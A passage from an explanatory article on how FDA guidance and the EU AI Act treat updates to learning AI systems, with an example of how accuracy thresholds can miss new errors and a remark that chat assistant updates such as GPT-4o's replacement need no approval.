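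The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The agency recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assess the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. A plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between sites, as in Hatherley's example of the two hospitals.

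How well a plan protects users depends on its tests. Suppose a plan allows any update that keeps accuracy at 90% or above. The update that raised correct diagnoses from 90 in 100 to 92 would pass, even if all eight of its errors were new. A manufacturer could block such an update by adding to the plan a minimum compatibility score, or a separate limit on new errors among the patients for whom doctors rely on the system most.

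The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that screens job applicants. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the provider specified and documented it at the first assessment. Article 15(4) also requires developers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, because a system could then learn from its own mistakes.

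The Act originally would have applied these requirements to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Neither set of rules requires advance approval for updates to a general-purpose chat assistant, so OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to replace GPT-4o.
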